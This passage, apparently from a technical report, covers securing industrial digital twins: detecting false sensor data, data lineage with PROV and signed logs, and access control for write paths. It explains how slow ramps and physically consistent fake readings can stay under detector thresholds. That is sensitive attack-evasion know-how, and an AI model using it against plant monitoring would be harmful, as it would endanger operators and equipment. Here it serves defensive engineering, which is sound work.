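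The pedestrian study cites a more general version of this rule, which says that a suitable estimator can recover the true state exactly if fewer than half of the measurements are corrupt and the rest contain enough information to determine it. Melbourne's counters do not meet the second condition even without an attack, because they cover only 1.18 percent of the street segments.

Sensors that are used to check each other also have to be independent, in ways that may not be obvious from a wiring diagram. Comparing three thermometers on one gateway protects against a broken thermometer but not against a compromised gateway, where an intruder can alter all three readings. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* simulates 15 instruments that send their data through three gateways. In 70 percent of its simulated attacks, the intruder alters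 at least two sensors behind the same gateway.

Engineers can also protect a few measurements particularly well. For the cooling loop, one may be enough. If nobody can alter the thermometer's reading of 51.25 °C, only a flow close to 3.2 agrees with it, and a false flow of 5 will always stand out. This works because the heat load is known. If it were unknown too, a false flow and a false heat load could together match the true temperature, and the engineers would have to protect a second measurement. Protecting the thermometer from tampering also doesn't stop it from giving a wrong reading because of a fault.

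*Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on a network of estimators that share their results. When each estimator compares its result with its neighbours', fewer attacks can go undetected, but the paper proves that some still can. Encoding certain channels between the estimators reduces the number further. The comparison does not guarantee security unless the data is also protected.

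### Checks over time

A slow ramp can keep each residual within normal noise, so some detectors add up small residuals over time. In the earlier ramp, with steps of a tenth of a degree, the residual settled at a third of a degree. Suppose the detector subtracts an allowance of 0.1 °C from each residual, adds the rest to a running total and raises an alarm when the total reaches 3 °C. Without noise, the alarm comes at the 17th update, when the twin's estimate is about 1.5 °C too low.

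A slower ramp would still go undetected. If the readings fell by 0.03 °C per update, the residual would never exceed the allowance and the total would stay at zero. The twin would be ten degrees wrong after about 340 updates. A smaller allowance would catch this ramp but also produce more false alarms from noise.

In *Digital Twin Degradation*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) applied a running total to three public data sets. SWaT comes from a water treatment testbed, HAI from an industrial control testbed and BATADAL from a simulated water network. They trained a twin on normal operation to predict readings up to ten steps ahead, then scored how unusual its errors were. They repeated the test with the twin's input delayed by ten steps.

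| Data set | Attacks caught, data on time | New false alarms per step | Attacks caught, data late | New false alarms per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 35 of 35 | 1.38% | 35 of 35 | 1.65% |
| HAI | 48 of 50 | 0.48% | 49 of 50 | 1.67% |
| BATADAL | 2 of 5 | 0.50% | 4 of 5 | 1.67% |

A false alarm rate of 1.67 percent means a new false alarm every 60 steps, which would be one a minute with one reading a second. The detector can hardly fire more often, because each alarm lasts 10 steps and it then ignores new triggers for 50. An attack counted as caught if at least one alarm occurred during it, so a detector that fires every 60 steps will catch almost any attack longer than that by chance.

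The detector caught two more of the BATADAL attacks when data arrived late, but its false alarms more than tripled. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that late data can make attacks more visible, but the rise in false alarms is a simpler explanation. The HAI result with on-time data is better evidence, since the detector caught 48 of 50 attacks with a false alarm about every 208 steps.

The pedestrian study compared its detector with older and newer ones after adjusting them all to raise false alarms in 1.1 percent of hours, or about eight hours a month. When an intruder controlled five counters and gradually biased their data over 30 days, 26 to 53 percent of the attacks were still undetected after a week, depending on the detector. The best detector took a median of 79 hours to raise an alarm. Replayed data was much easier to detect, with 3 to 18 percent of attacks missed.

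### Physical cross-checks

The Melbourne twin's best protection against coordinated changes is the constraint that links streets with counters to streets without them. The number of people entering a junction should equal the number leaving it, apart from those who use nearby buildings, stations or car parks. The twin adds any violation to its alarm score.

To measure the conservation rule's benefit, the researchers gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of the twin and searched for the most damaging change that would not set off the alarm. An attacker controlling one counter could make the twin assign 9.4 percent of pedestrian traffic to the wrong place without the rule and 4.3 percent with it. An attacker controlling 20 of the 58 counters could misplace 62.8 percent without the rule and about 51 percent with it. Control of that many counters lets the attacker invent a pattern of foot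 traffic that nearly obeys the rule.

The rule also helped when five counters reported false but mutually consistent numbers, cutting the median time to an alarm from 95 hours to 31. However, it also raised the twin's average error by 1.5 percent. Most of the protection disappeared when the researchers replaced the real street map with one that linked nearby counters by distance, so most of the benefit came from using the routes people can walk. These estimates come from one search method in one city, and a better search could find more damaging changes.

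### Independent twins and a vote

Voas and colleagues suggest a vote between independently built twins, an idea from safety-critical software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program. If three twins of the cooling loop are each badly wrong 5 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, at least two will be wrong together only about 0.7 percent of the time.

Shared data removes much of this benefit. If corrupted records in a common historian make all three twins wrong 2 percent of the time, and other causes account for the rest of each twin's errors, the majority will be wrong about 2.3 percent of the time. Adding more twins can't bring that rate below 2 percent. For the cooling loop, it would be better to build one twin from the electricity meter and the laws of physics and another from past readings than to have three teams fit models to the same historian. Voas and colleagues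 propose the vote but report no test of it on digital twins.

### Drift or attack?

A worn thermometer and an attacker who gradually alters readings can produce identical data. When they do, analyzing the readings cannot reveal the cause. An investigator needs other evidence, such as a comparison with a new thermometer or a record of who had access to the data. Attacks may still leave clues in the readings. A replay attack repeats the noise in earlier readings, and a compromised gateway can change the readings of several sensors at once, while the effects of heat and dust tend to vary with the weather.

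To test how much such clues can reveal, the oilfield study simulated four wells with faults, weather effects and attacks. It trained a classifier to use the twin's residuals to tell these causes apart. By design, some single-sensor faults and attacks were almost identical. The alarm was set to allow one false alarm every 20 days, and the main test produced about one every 37 days.

| Cause | Detected | Median delay | Correct cause at the alarm | Correct cause six hours later |
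|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 91% | 7.3 hours | 74% | 79% |
| Weather | 96% | 8.2 hours | 81% | 86% |
| Attack | 100% | 1.7 hours | 42% | 73% |

The system detected attacks soonest but was worst at identifying them as attacks, because the first two time windows of an attack often look like a fault. Gradual changes were hard to classify even when the evidence was clear. The classifier gave the right cause for 48 percent of the time windows with sensor drift and 57 percent of those with a malicious ramp. When an attacker knew the twin's physical relations and kept the residuals near zero, the system raised an alarm in 45 percent of cases and identified an attack in only 2 percent.

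Acting on the most likely cause was therefore a poor policy. The study used invented costs and made a missed attack by far the most expensive mistake. Under those costs, acting on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as treating every alarm as an attack. Sending unclear cases to an analyst cost less than either, and waiting six hours before deciding cost less still. But the study assigned no cost to the wait, during which a real attack would continue.

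The system's performance also depended on the site. When the researchers moved it unchanged to another simulated oilfield, false alarms rose to about one every two days and the system labelled every alarm an attack. Refitting the twin with normal data from the new site largely solved the problem, but someone again has to judge that those data are normal.

A sudden, real change can also look like an attack. In the first month of the COVID-19 pandemic, Melbourne's pedestrian counts fell by an order of magnitude, and the detectors tested on that period flagged between 42 and 83 percent of hours, although the data contained no injected attack. The twin's adaptive threshold, which moves until alarms return to about 1 percent of hours, took 19 days to adjust. With a fixed threshold, alarms never returned to that level. The adaptive threshold adjusts regardless of why the scores have changed, so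 a long attack could gradually silence the alarm in the same way.

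## Data lineage: recording where data came from and what changed it

Data lineage is the record of where data came from, who or what changed it, and which models and outputs used it. Engineers need it as soon as they suspect a fault. A residual test may show that a flow meter's readings are inconsistent with the rest of the cooling loop, but not which training sets contain those readings or which pump settings depend on them.

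ODNI uses "lineage" for the route data has taken, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as one part of provenance, which also covers ownership and legal rights. The book adds the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that also covers the decision and action that followed. A digital twin that influences real equipment needs decision–action lineage.

### What the record has to contain

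*Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a proposal for linking twins from different fields, recommends that engineers be able to trace every important output to its data source, time, model version, parameters and uncertainty. Each version of the data or model should also have an identifier, a date, a reason for the change and a range of conditions in which it is valid. For the cooling loop, the record would contain at least the following:

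| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of each reading | the flow meter's serial number, position and unit |
| Calibration | the date, the result and the instrument used for comparison |
| Each change to the data | the cleaning rule, the program version, the person responsible and the time |
| Each model version | the training set, the fitting program and the constant it produced |
| Each forecast | the model version and the live readings behind it |
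| Each action | the new pump setting and who approved it |

The reason for a change is easy to leave out of the record. If the loop's constant rises by 2 percent, an engineer can do little with the date alone, but a note that someone installed hotter machinery would explain the rise. *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* (2025) adds that the record should follow a twin through every update, move and rollback until its retirement. Otherwise, someone investigating a bad decision made in May could examine the twin's June version by mistake.

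### The cooling loop as a graph

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, gives lineage records a common form. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a reading or a pump. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for what happened.

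W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the links from the article to the chart, then to the regional totals behind it and the government data set they came from. She also finds the name of the person who compiled the totals and drew the chart, and the company he worked for.

An engineer could trace a pump setting in the same way. Arrows in a PROV graph point from the later thing to the earlier one, so the trace runs backwards:

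1. The pump setting is an entity. It leads to the operator who chose it, an agent, and to the forecast that the operator saw.
2. A simulation run, an activity, generated the forecast. It used one version of the model and the latest live readings.
3. A training run generated that version of the model. It used a training set and the fitting program, and an engineer was responsible for it.
4. A cleaning step generated the training set. It used raw readings from the historian and a list of rules, which PROV calls a plan.
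5. The flow meter and the thermometer produced the raw readings, and each has its own calibration record.

PROV is a general standard with no special terms for sensors, so *Virtual Process Dossier* (2026) combines it with SSN/SOSA, a vocabulary for sensors and what they observe. The paper's example is a production line that heats and presses sheets of fibre.

A lineage record should distinguish the data a training run used from the data the model derives from. W3C points out that an artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, so the finished painting does not derive from that paint even though the artist used it. Similarly, a training run might open a file of July readings and discard all of them. If those readings turned out to be corrupted, a record that lists only which files the run opened would lead engineers to suspect a model the readings never affected.

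Engineers also have to decide how much data each lineage link should cover. At one reading a second, a sensor would need about 31.5 million links a year if each reading had its own, or 365 if each day's file had one. With daily links, a fault that began at noon makes the whole day's data suspect. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which applies PROV to eleven industrial data sources, uses coarser links because tracking every statement takes much more computation.

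### Tracing a faulty meter

Suppose engineers refit the cooling loop's constant at the start of each quarter, using the previous quarter's readings. The flow meter reads 20 percent low from the beginning of March until a technician repairs it at the end of July. The table shows the twin's forecasts at a true flow of 5, when the water is actually at 40 °C.

| Period | Model version and its training data | Constant | Live flow readings | Forecast |
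|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1, October–December | 100 | correct | 40.0 °C |
| March | 1, October–December | 100 | 20% low | 45.0 °C |
| April–June | 2, January–March | 91.2 | 20% low | 42.8 °C |
| July | 3, April–June | 80 | 20% low | 40.0 °C |
| August–September | 3, April–June | 80 | correct | 36.0 °C |
| October–December | 4, July–September | 91.2 | correct | 38.2 °C |

The forecasts were wrong for nine months, although the meter was faulty for only five. An engineer who checked only the period of the fault would miss the errors from August to December, when the meter was working but the forecasts were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because the water is hotter than the twin predicts.

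The forecasts for July are correct because the two errors cancel, but a setting chosen in July can still cause trouble after the meter is repaired. Suppose an operator asks the twin for the flow that will keep the outlet at 45 °C. The twin returns 3.2, and the controller slows the pump until the meter reads 3.2. The true flow is then 4, and the water is at 45 °C as intended. After the repair, the controller still targets 3.2, so it slows the pump to a true flow of 3.2 and the outlet reaches 51.25 °C, which is above the alarm limit. The engineers should therefore trace the affected settings before the technician repairs the meter.

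Each missing record makes this search wider or less reliable. Without regular calibration records, the engineers wouldn't know that the fault began in March. If the last successful check was in the previous September, they would have to suspect every reading since then, including the good ones used to train version 1. If the record didn't connect training sets to model versions, all four versions would be suspect. Without a record of which live readings each forecast used, the engineers would overlook the problem in March, when the model was sound but its input was wrong. If nobody had recorded which forecast led to which pump setting, the engineers would know that three versions were bad but would have to recheck every setting by hand.

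### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

A lineage record is useful as evidence only if people can detect changes to it. Guidance that NSA and its partners published in May 2025 recommends several tools for this, each of which makes up for a weakness in another.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one flow reading in the file from 4.0 to 3.2 produces a completely different hash, so an engineer who kept the original hash can detect the change by recalculating the hash and comparing the two. This check fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash.

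A digital signature prevents that substitution. The owner of the data uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The NSA recommends signing a data set when it arrives and having whoever revises it later sign each revision. But an intruder without the key could still delete a signed file, or replace it with an older version whose signature is also valid.

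An append-only log makes deletions and substitutions visible. Nobody overwrites an entry, and a correction becomes a new entry with a description of what changed. The usual structure is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash called the root. With eight readings, a program hashes each reading, then hashes the results in pairs to get four, then two and finally one. To show that the first reading belongs to the log, someone has to supply only three other hashes:

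$$R = H\big(H(H(h_1 \| h_2) \| h_{3\text{-}4}) \| h_{5\text{-}8}\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, ‖ means joining two hashes end to end, *h*₁ is the hash of the reading, and the other three *h* terms are the supplied hashes. If *R* equals the stored root, the reading is the one that went into the log. The number of supplied hashes grows slowly with the size of the log, reaching 14 for 10,000 entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

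All of this depends on the stored root. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) assumes that an attacker cannot change the root, and suggests keeping it in a secure hardware module or a remote append-only store. A remote store run by the same company may not be enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that a log controlled by one operator loses its value when that operator is a party to the dispute. If a plant and its pump supplier might disagree about who caused an accident, the plant could send each day's root to the supplier.

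Someone also has to check the record before using the data. The NSA recommends verifying the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the engineers should stop the run and audit the whole database for changes.

### A signed reading from a faulty sensor

These tools protect data only from the moment someone first hashes or signs it. They would not detect the error in the earlier example, where the thermometer signs a reading of 40 °C when the water is at 45 °C.

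| Check | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | matches | the reading has not changed since the thermometer's software hashed it |
| Signature | valid | it came from a device with the thermometer's key |
| Append-only log | entry present and in order | nobody has removed or replaced it |
| Calibration record | two years overdue | there is a reason to doubt it |
| Second thermometer | 45 °C | one of the two thermometers is wrong |

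The cryptographic checks all pass, as they should, but none of them can show that the reading is true. *ChainGuards* (Aguincha, Eisa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in blockchains as "garbage in, garbage out".

The lineage record still helps because it shows that calibration is overdue, which gives the engineers a reason to fetch the second thermometer. If a recent calibration certificate for the second thermometer establishes which instrument is wrong, they should add a corrected value to the log without deleting the false one. Anyone who later investigates why a model trained on that data performed badly will need to see the value used in training.

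### How lineage breaks without an attack

Routine work can also break the lineage record. One of the NSA's examples is a data field that changes from miles to kilometres. Suppose that a replacement flow meter in the cooling loop reports imperial gallons per minute, but the software reads the values as US gallons. An imperial gallon is about 20 percent larger, so every recorded flow would be about 17 percent too low, and the fitted constant would be about 83 instead of 100. The damage would be close to that of the faulty meter, even though both the old and the new meter work perfectly.

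Manual exports are another weak point. An engineer who copies readings into a spreadsheet, deletes some rows and uploads the result has cut the link to the historian, and often nobody records which rows were deleted. Overwritten files cause a similar problem. If every training set is saved under the same file name, the record for version 2 of the model will soon lead to the data for version 4. A stored hash would reveal the mismatch but couldn't restore the old file.

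Simulated data can also lose the label that identifies it as simulated. *Towards Reproducible Test Annotation for Cyber-Physical Energy Systems using Ontology-driven Dataspaces* (2026) describes a twin of a solar power installation, trained on a reference data set that includes measured power. Engineers then use the twin to estimate power for a second data set that has sunlight readings but no power measurements. A provenance record links these estimates to the original data and model. If someone removed that link and used the estimates as measurements, a new twin trained on them would learn the first twin's errors. Its forecasts might also match the data very well, because the data came from a model.

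The training data behind a supplier's model may be entirely unknown. NSA advises buyers to ask the developers of a foundation model, a large general model that others adapt, for assurances about their data sources. Buyers should also consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contains nothing known to be compromised, although a supplier that had never looked for bad data could honestly sign one. NSA says that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. A model's ancestry also matters for voting between twins, because two twins from different companies are not independent if both companies adapted the same foundation model.

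Aguincha and colleagues document in detail a cherry pilot project in Portugal's Fundão region that shows how quickly records diverge. The project involved no digital twin or attack. Pickers put the cherries into unmarked boxes, and the factory assigned batch numbers only after weighing the fruit. A sensor company then recorded which field lot had become which factory lot and pallet.

For one pallet that left the farm on 7 July, the sensor company and the factory recorded different parent lots. They also recorded different varieties, "Lapins" and "T", although "T" was probably the factory's internal code. Two days later, according to the log, the pallet travelled to a depot in Porto in 1 hour and 45 minutes. Aguincha and colleagues consider this unrealistically short and suspect that someone logged the departure late. There was no location data after the depot. The researchers report no harm,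 but in a recall the two sets of records would have led inspectors to different lots of fruit.

### Blockchain or a plain signed log?

A blockchain is an append-only log copied across many computers, which follow a procedure for agreeing on each new block of entries. Anyone can join a public blockchain such as Ethereum, whereas a private one, such as those built with the Hyperledger Fabric software, admits only approved members. Many proposals for digital twins include a blockchain. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe stored blocks as immutable, "ensuring the data/record reliability". That claim is reasonable for the record, but the data can still be wrong, as the signed reading from the faulty thermometer shows. A blockchain would also have preserved both versions of the cherry pallet's history without showing which was right.

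Ly and Shojaei (2026), in *Public and private blockchain for decentralized digital building twins*, tested both kinds of blockchain in a university building in Virginia. A small computer collected temperature, humidity, carbon monoxide and light readings and sent them to the building's twin through a blockchain every 60 seconds. On Ethereum, the test network charged no real money, but at January 2025 prices each update would have cost $6.76, or about $3.6 million a year for one room. Nearly all of this is the fee for the outside service that fetches the readings and passes them to the blockchain.

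The Fabric version had no transaction fees. Ly and Shojaei report that it handled 591 transactions a second, but they measured this on requests to read data, which do not require the members to agree on a new entry. To keep the demonstration simple, they ran both member organizations on the same machine, so an intruder who took over that machine would control both copies. In both versions, all the readings came from one small computer, and the blockchain would store any false values it sent.

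Writing to Fabric is slower. Aguincha and colleagues stored 1,000 events one after another on a laptop, with an average delay of 2.15 seconds each. The delays varied little, which suggests that most of the time was spent waiting for a block to close. Sending the events in parallel cut the total time to under a minute. *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Hyperledger Fabric* (Melo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments and models in which changes in block size and in the rate of new transactions could increase delays by 1,500 percent and cut throughput by 70 percent.

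Yağız and colleagues tested a Merkle-tree log with no blockchain:

| System | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle-tree log, Yağız and colleagues | adding artificial entries on one workstation | over 130,000 a second |
| Fabric, Aguincha and colleagues | writing events one at a time on a laptop | 2.15 seconds each |
| Fabric, Ly and Shojaei | reading stored data | 591 a second |
| Ethereum, Ly and Shojaei | one update a minute on a test network | $6.76 each |

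The comparison is not entirely fair, because hashing entries on one machine is much easier than getting several organizations to agree on them. The plain log needed less than 5 megabytes of memory for 10,000 entries, and checking one entry took about 22 milliseconds. The check found every altered entry, whether the researchers had changed 1 percent of them or half. That result follows from the mathematics and mainly shows that the software works. Nobody has yet tested the system on real plant data, on small devices or against a determined attacker.

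For a plant with one owner, a plain signed log is better than a blockchain, provided that the owner regularly sends the log's root hash to someone outside. The log is faster and cheaper, and gives the same evidence that nobody has altered an old entry. A blockchain makes more sense when several companies share a twin and none of them trusts another to run the log.

Even then, the companies can keep the readings elsewhere and put only hashes on the blockchain. *A Scientific Data Integrity system based on Blockchain* (2026) does this with measurements and simulations, whose large files stay in ordinary storage. At Ly and Shojaei's price, publishing one root a day would cost about $2,500 a year. The companies would still have to look after the files, since nobody can reconstruct a lost reading from its hash.

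Twin definitions are good candidates for published hashes because they change rarely and a single bad one can affect many twins. Voas and colleagues suggest posting a definition's hash on a public web page so that users can check their own copy against it. An intruder might alter the page, so they suggest a blockchain as a stronger option, or identical copies in separate places, such as offline backups.

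NSA recommends an append-only signed database where feasible but notes that owners may need to delete data that is no longer relevant. Deletion is difficult if the data itself is on a blockchain.

### Delay and storage at sensor rates

The NSA recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. This matters for industrial sensors because devices installed today may still be in use when such computers exist, and they are hard to update remotely (Sie, 2026, *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum*). The new signatures are much larger than the old ones. In Sie's example, a record is 116 bytes, while a signature under the new standard ML-DSA-44 is 2,420 bytes.

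At one record a second, a device would produce about 10 megabytes of data and 209 megabytes of signatures a day. Signing one Merkle root for every 100 records instead would reduce the signatures to about 2 megabytes. Sie's own measurements are of the cost of checking signatures on Ethereum. Signing every record individually would cost 8.7 times as much there with the new signatures as with today's, even if Ethereum added built-in support for the new ones.

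Making an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 23 to 72 milliseconds on a small microcontroller, depending on how much memory is available. This is fast enough for a thermometer that reports once a second but too slow to sign each reading from a vibration sensor that takes thousands a second. The most compact form of SLH-DSA, another new standard, takes 46 seconds per signature on the same kind of chip. *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures* (2026) found that signing with ML-DSA-44 used only 19 to 24 percent more energy than today's usual method on 32-bit devices, and 1.3 percent more on a Raspberry Pi 4, a more powerful small computer.

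Signing in batches also adds a delay. With 100 records in a batch and one record a second, the oldest reading waits over a minute and a half for its signature. This hardly matters for training data, which may stay in the historian for months. A controller that must respond within a second can't wait that long, so the live readings it bases commands on need separate protection on their way to the twin.

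Some signature schemes also create a new maintenance risk. LMS, one of the schemes Sie tested, uses a series of keys, each of which must be used to sign only once. If a technician restores a device from a backup, its key counter may return to an earlier value and the device may reuse a key, which could let someone forge its signatures. Sie recommends keeping the counter in secure hardware and advancing it by a safety margin at every restart.

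### Standards and adoption in 2025 and 2026

PROV has been a W3C standard since 2013. *Data provenance, curation and quality in metrology* (2021) presented it to measurement specialists, the people who calibrate sensors. The fibre-pressing and eleven-source projects, both from 2026, build on it too. These are research projects, so they show that PROV can describe industrial data but not how widely companies use it.

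OpenLineage, a more recent specification, gives data-processing programs a common format for reporting which data sets each run read and wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases its lineage system design on it. With automatic reports, engineers do not have to write everything down, but a plant would probably still have to add its calibration records and the operators' decisions. A spreadsheet edited by hand would not appear in the reports unless someone registered it.

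Much of this record-keeping is voluntary for now. The joint guidance of May 2025 only recommends practices, and it describes data management tools as an active area of research. The format of the records matters less than their contents. *Twinning for Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Networks* calls blockchain-backed mechanisms "optional protection" and no substitute for deciding which records to keep.

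## Access control: who may change data, models and commands

Access control can stop someone from changing a digital twin's data, whereas a lineage record can only show afterwards who changed it. Access control sets and enforces rules on who or what may read, write or run each resource. In the cooling loop, for example, a rule might let every engineer read the stored flows but let only the historian's collection program add new ones.

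### Identity, roles and permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether it is allowed. A technician who logs in with a badge and a code has passed authentication, but the historian should still refuse that technician's request to delete last month's readings. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) notes that a request may also come from a program or a device, which must act on the authority of a person or organization.

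The simplest method is to attach to each file a list of the people who may use it, but someone has to remember to remove names. An engineer who moves from the data team to the control room and then to purchasing may otherwise keep the write access from both earlier jobs.

Role-based rules attach permissions to jobs. A technician may enter calibration results, a data engineer may run the cleaning program, and an operator may change the pump setting. When people change jobs, an administrator changes their role, which removes the old permissions. Roles multiply when permissions also depend on circumstances, a problem known as role explosion. A company with four jobs, three sites and separate rules for normal running and maintenance could need 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 roles.

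Attribute-based rules avoid this by testing facts about the person, the resource and the situation at the moment of the request. A rule for changing the flow meter's calibration might be:

$$\text{allow} = \text{technician} \land \text{trained this year} \land \text{meter due for service} \land \text{pump stopped}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false condition blocks the change. The rule depends on the training register and the service schedule. Anyone who can edit either record can give themselves permission, so both need as much protection as the calibration itself.

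*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the rights its task requires. *Zero trust* applies this to every request, assuming that an intruder is already inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely around the departure area. Zero trust puts a checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. A policy engine decides whether to allow each request, and an enforcement point opens or blocks the connection. A display program with permission to read the historian would need separate permission to open the model store.

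Like signatures, none of these rules tests whether data is true.

### Writing matters more than reading

Altering a plant's forecast requires write access, and permission to change one stored constant can be enough, even without permission to read anything else. Integrity therefore depends mainly on who can change data, but security policies have often concentrated on who can read it. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that earlier work had favoured secrecy, which the defence establishment needed, over the integrity that businesses needed.

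In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), CISA and its partners advise owners to control who can modify data as well as who can view it, and they mention data poisoning. But they prioritize two kinds of data, and their reasons are still mostly about secrecy. Network and logic diagrams are valuable to adversaries for years, and measurements such as flow rates can reveal trade secrets or patterns of activity.

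A read-only account is safer than one that can write, but it still helps an intruder prepare. Xiao and Weng's physically consistent false data, for example, required a store of past measurements.

Permission to run a program can amount to permission to write, which is easy to overlook. An engineer who may run the cooling loop's fitting program on any file can change the constant without direct access to it. To find out who can change the pump's speed, the owner has to trace every program and file that affects it and list who can write to or run each one.

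### Eight write paths into a twin

Voas and colleagues point out that twins and twin definitions are computer files that software can read, write and execute. The table lists these files and the other places where someone could change the cooling loop's twin or what it does.

| Write path | What one stolen account could change | Control that limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor gateway | live readings from every sensor behind it | a signing key in each sensor, and a second sensor on another gateway |
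| Data store | past readings, and so the next fitted constant | accounts that can add readings but not edit them |
| Labels | which past records count as faults | a second person who checks a sample |
| Training code | every model trained from then on | another engineer's review before the code can run |
| Model store | the model in use, without any retraining | a twin that loads only models with an approver's signature |
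| Twin definition | every twin created from it | two approvals and a published hash |
| Display | what the operator sees | display software that only maintenance staff can change, and a separately wired gauge |
| Command channel | the pump's speed | permission to write one setting only, and limits inside the controller |

The effects differ in speed and reach. A false command changes the pump's operation within seconds. An edit to the data store may have no effect until the next retraining, which gives engineers time to find it. A bad twin definition could affect forty pumps at once, or none until someone creates the next twin.

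Labels and training code deserve more attention than they usually get, because an intruder can use them to corrupt a model without changing any readings. Suppose the plant also has a fault detector, trained on hours that engineers have marked "normal" or "fault". Someone who marked the hours above 48 °C as normal would teach it to ignore overheating, and a hash of the temperature readings would still match. One new line in the cleaning rules could drop every reading above 45 °C from all future training sets without changing the data in the historian.

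The controls in the table help only if different write paths require different accounts. If one administrator's account can use all eight paths, an attacker who steals that account can use them all too. A useful first check is therefore to count the write paths each account can use.

### The Clark–Wilson model

Clark and Wilson based their model on ordinary commercial practice. When a bank clerk enters a payment, a program takes the amount from one account and adds it to another, so that the books still balance. The clerk does not type a new balance into a customer's account.

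In the model, protected data, such as the balances, are *constrained data items*, and unchecked new input is *unconstrained*. Only certified programs, or *transformation procedures*, may change protected data, and each must leave it in a valid state. A separate *integrity verification procedure* tests whether the data is valid. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and every procedure logs enough for someone to reconstruct what it did. To separate duties, the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

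A plant could apply the model to the approval of a retrained model as follows:

| Person | Procedure | Data it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | cleaning program | training set |
| Model engineer | fitting program | candidate model |
| Test engineer | comparison with independent measurements | test record |
| Plant engineer | release program | model in use |

A fifth person certifies the programs and maintains the list of permissions, but may not run any of the four.

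One example is the model refitted in April, after the flow meter's fault in March, with a constant of 91.2. The raw readings are unconstrained data, and the cleaning program accepts them because they look plausible. The fitting program then produces the candidate model. The test engineer compares the candidate's predictions with readings from a recently calibrated meter that does not feed the historian. At a flow of 5, the candidate predicts 38.2 °C and the water is at 40 °C, which is within the 2 °C tolerance. At a flow of 4, it predicts 42.8 °C and the water is at 45 °C, so it fails. The release program blocks any candidate without a passing test record, so the plant engineer cannot install it even by mistake.

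If the certified test had covered only a flow of 5, the bad model would have gone into use even though everyone had followed the rules. The procedure has to specify the conditions in which an error would matter.

Splitting duties also makes a stolen account less useful. Suppose each engineer's account has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, and an intruder needs both the test engineer's and the plant engineer's. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.04 percent. But if one server manages both accounts, an intruder who takes over the server gets both. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with several other US departments and the FBI, describes how this risk arises in practice. Intruders such as those behind the Volt Typhoon campaign can steal credentials from Active Directory, software that manages an organization's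 accounts. If business and plant networks share those credentials, the intruders can move from one network to the other. The document recommends keeping the two account systems entirely separate.

The Clark–Wilson model fits machine learning less well than it fits bookkeeping. Whoever certifies a procedure that takes in unchecked data must show that it converts every possible input to valid data or rejects it. This is feasible for a payment program, because everyone knows what balanced books look like, but not for a program that fits a model to sensor readings, because false readings can obey all the physics encoded in the program. Clark–Wilson can control who changes a twin and by what route, but the evidence that a new version is right has to come from the test. Requiring a second person's approval also gives no protection if the two people conspire or the approver signs everything without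 looking.

Industrial plants already have a similar practice called management of change. In the version that CISA and its co-authors recommend, engineering, safety, operations and maintenance specialists review each proposed change, a manager authorizes it, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change. This process is too slow for a plant that retrains its twin every night. The reviewers could instead approve the training procedure and a range of acceptable constants, then review only models whose constants fall outside the range. Engineers should fix the range around an independently checked constant to prevent the gradual drift described earlier.

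### One target instead of many

A plant without a digital twin may have hundreds of sensors and controllers, each with its own connection, and an intruder might have to break into many of them to understand or control the whole plant. Voas and colleagues warn that a twin removes this obstacle by gathering the data and the controls in one place. If the twin is compromised, they write, the attacker has "total access to all data about the instrumented object".

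They add that a twin can make the stolen controls easier to use. In the controller, the intruder might find a numbered memory location with no explanation of what it does. In the twin, the same setting might appear as "pump speed" next to a picture of the pump, with a simulation that shows what a new value would do. CISA and its partners say intruders can also use stored data to plan attacks with a more targeted engineering effect.

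These are reasoned warnings; Voas and colleagues do not report an attack that worked this way. Whether an intruder gains total access also depends on the design. The cooling loop's twin has to read the flow and temperature, but its command account needs permission to write only the pump's target flow. With only that permission, an intruder who stole the account could not switch off the alarm or change the controller's program. Centralization can also help the defender, because it is easier to require strong authentication and keep good logs on one server than on hundreds of cheap sensors. That benefit disappears if the server's operators give the twin broad rights to avoid listing the ones it needs.

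### One-way export and two-way links

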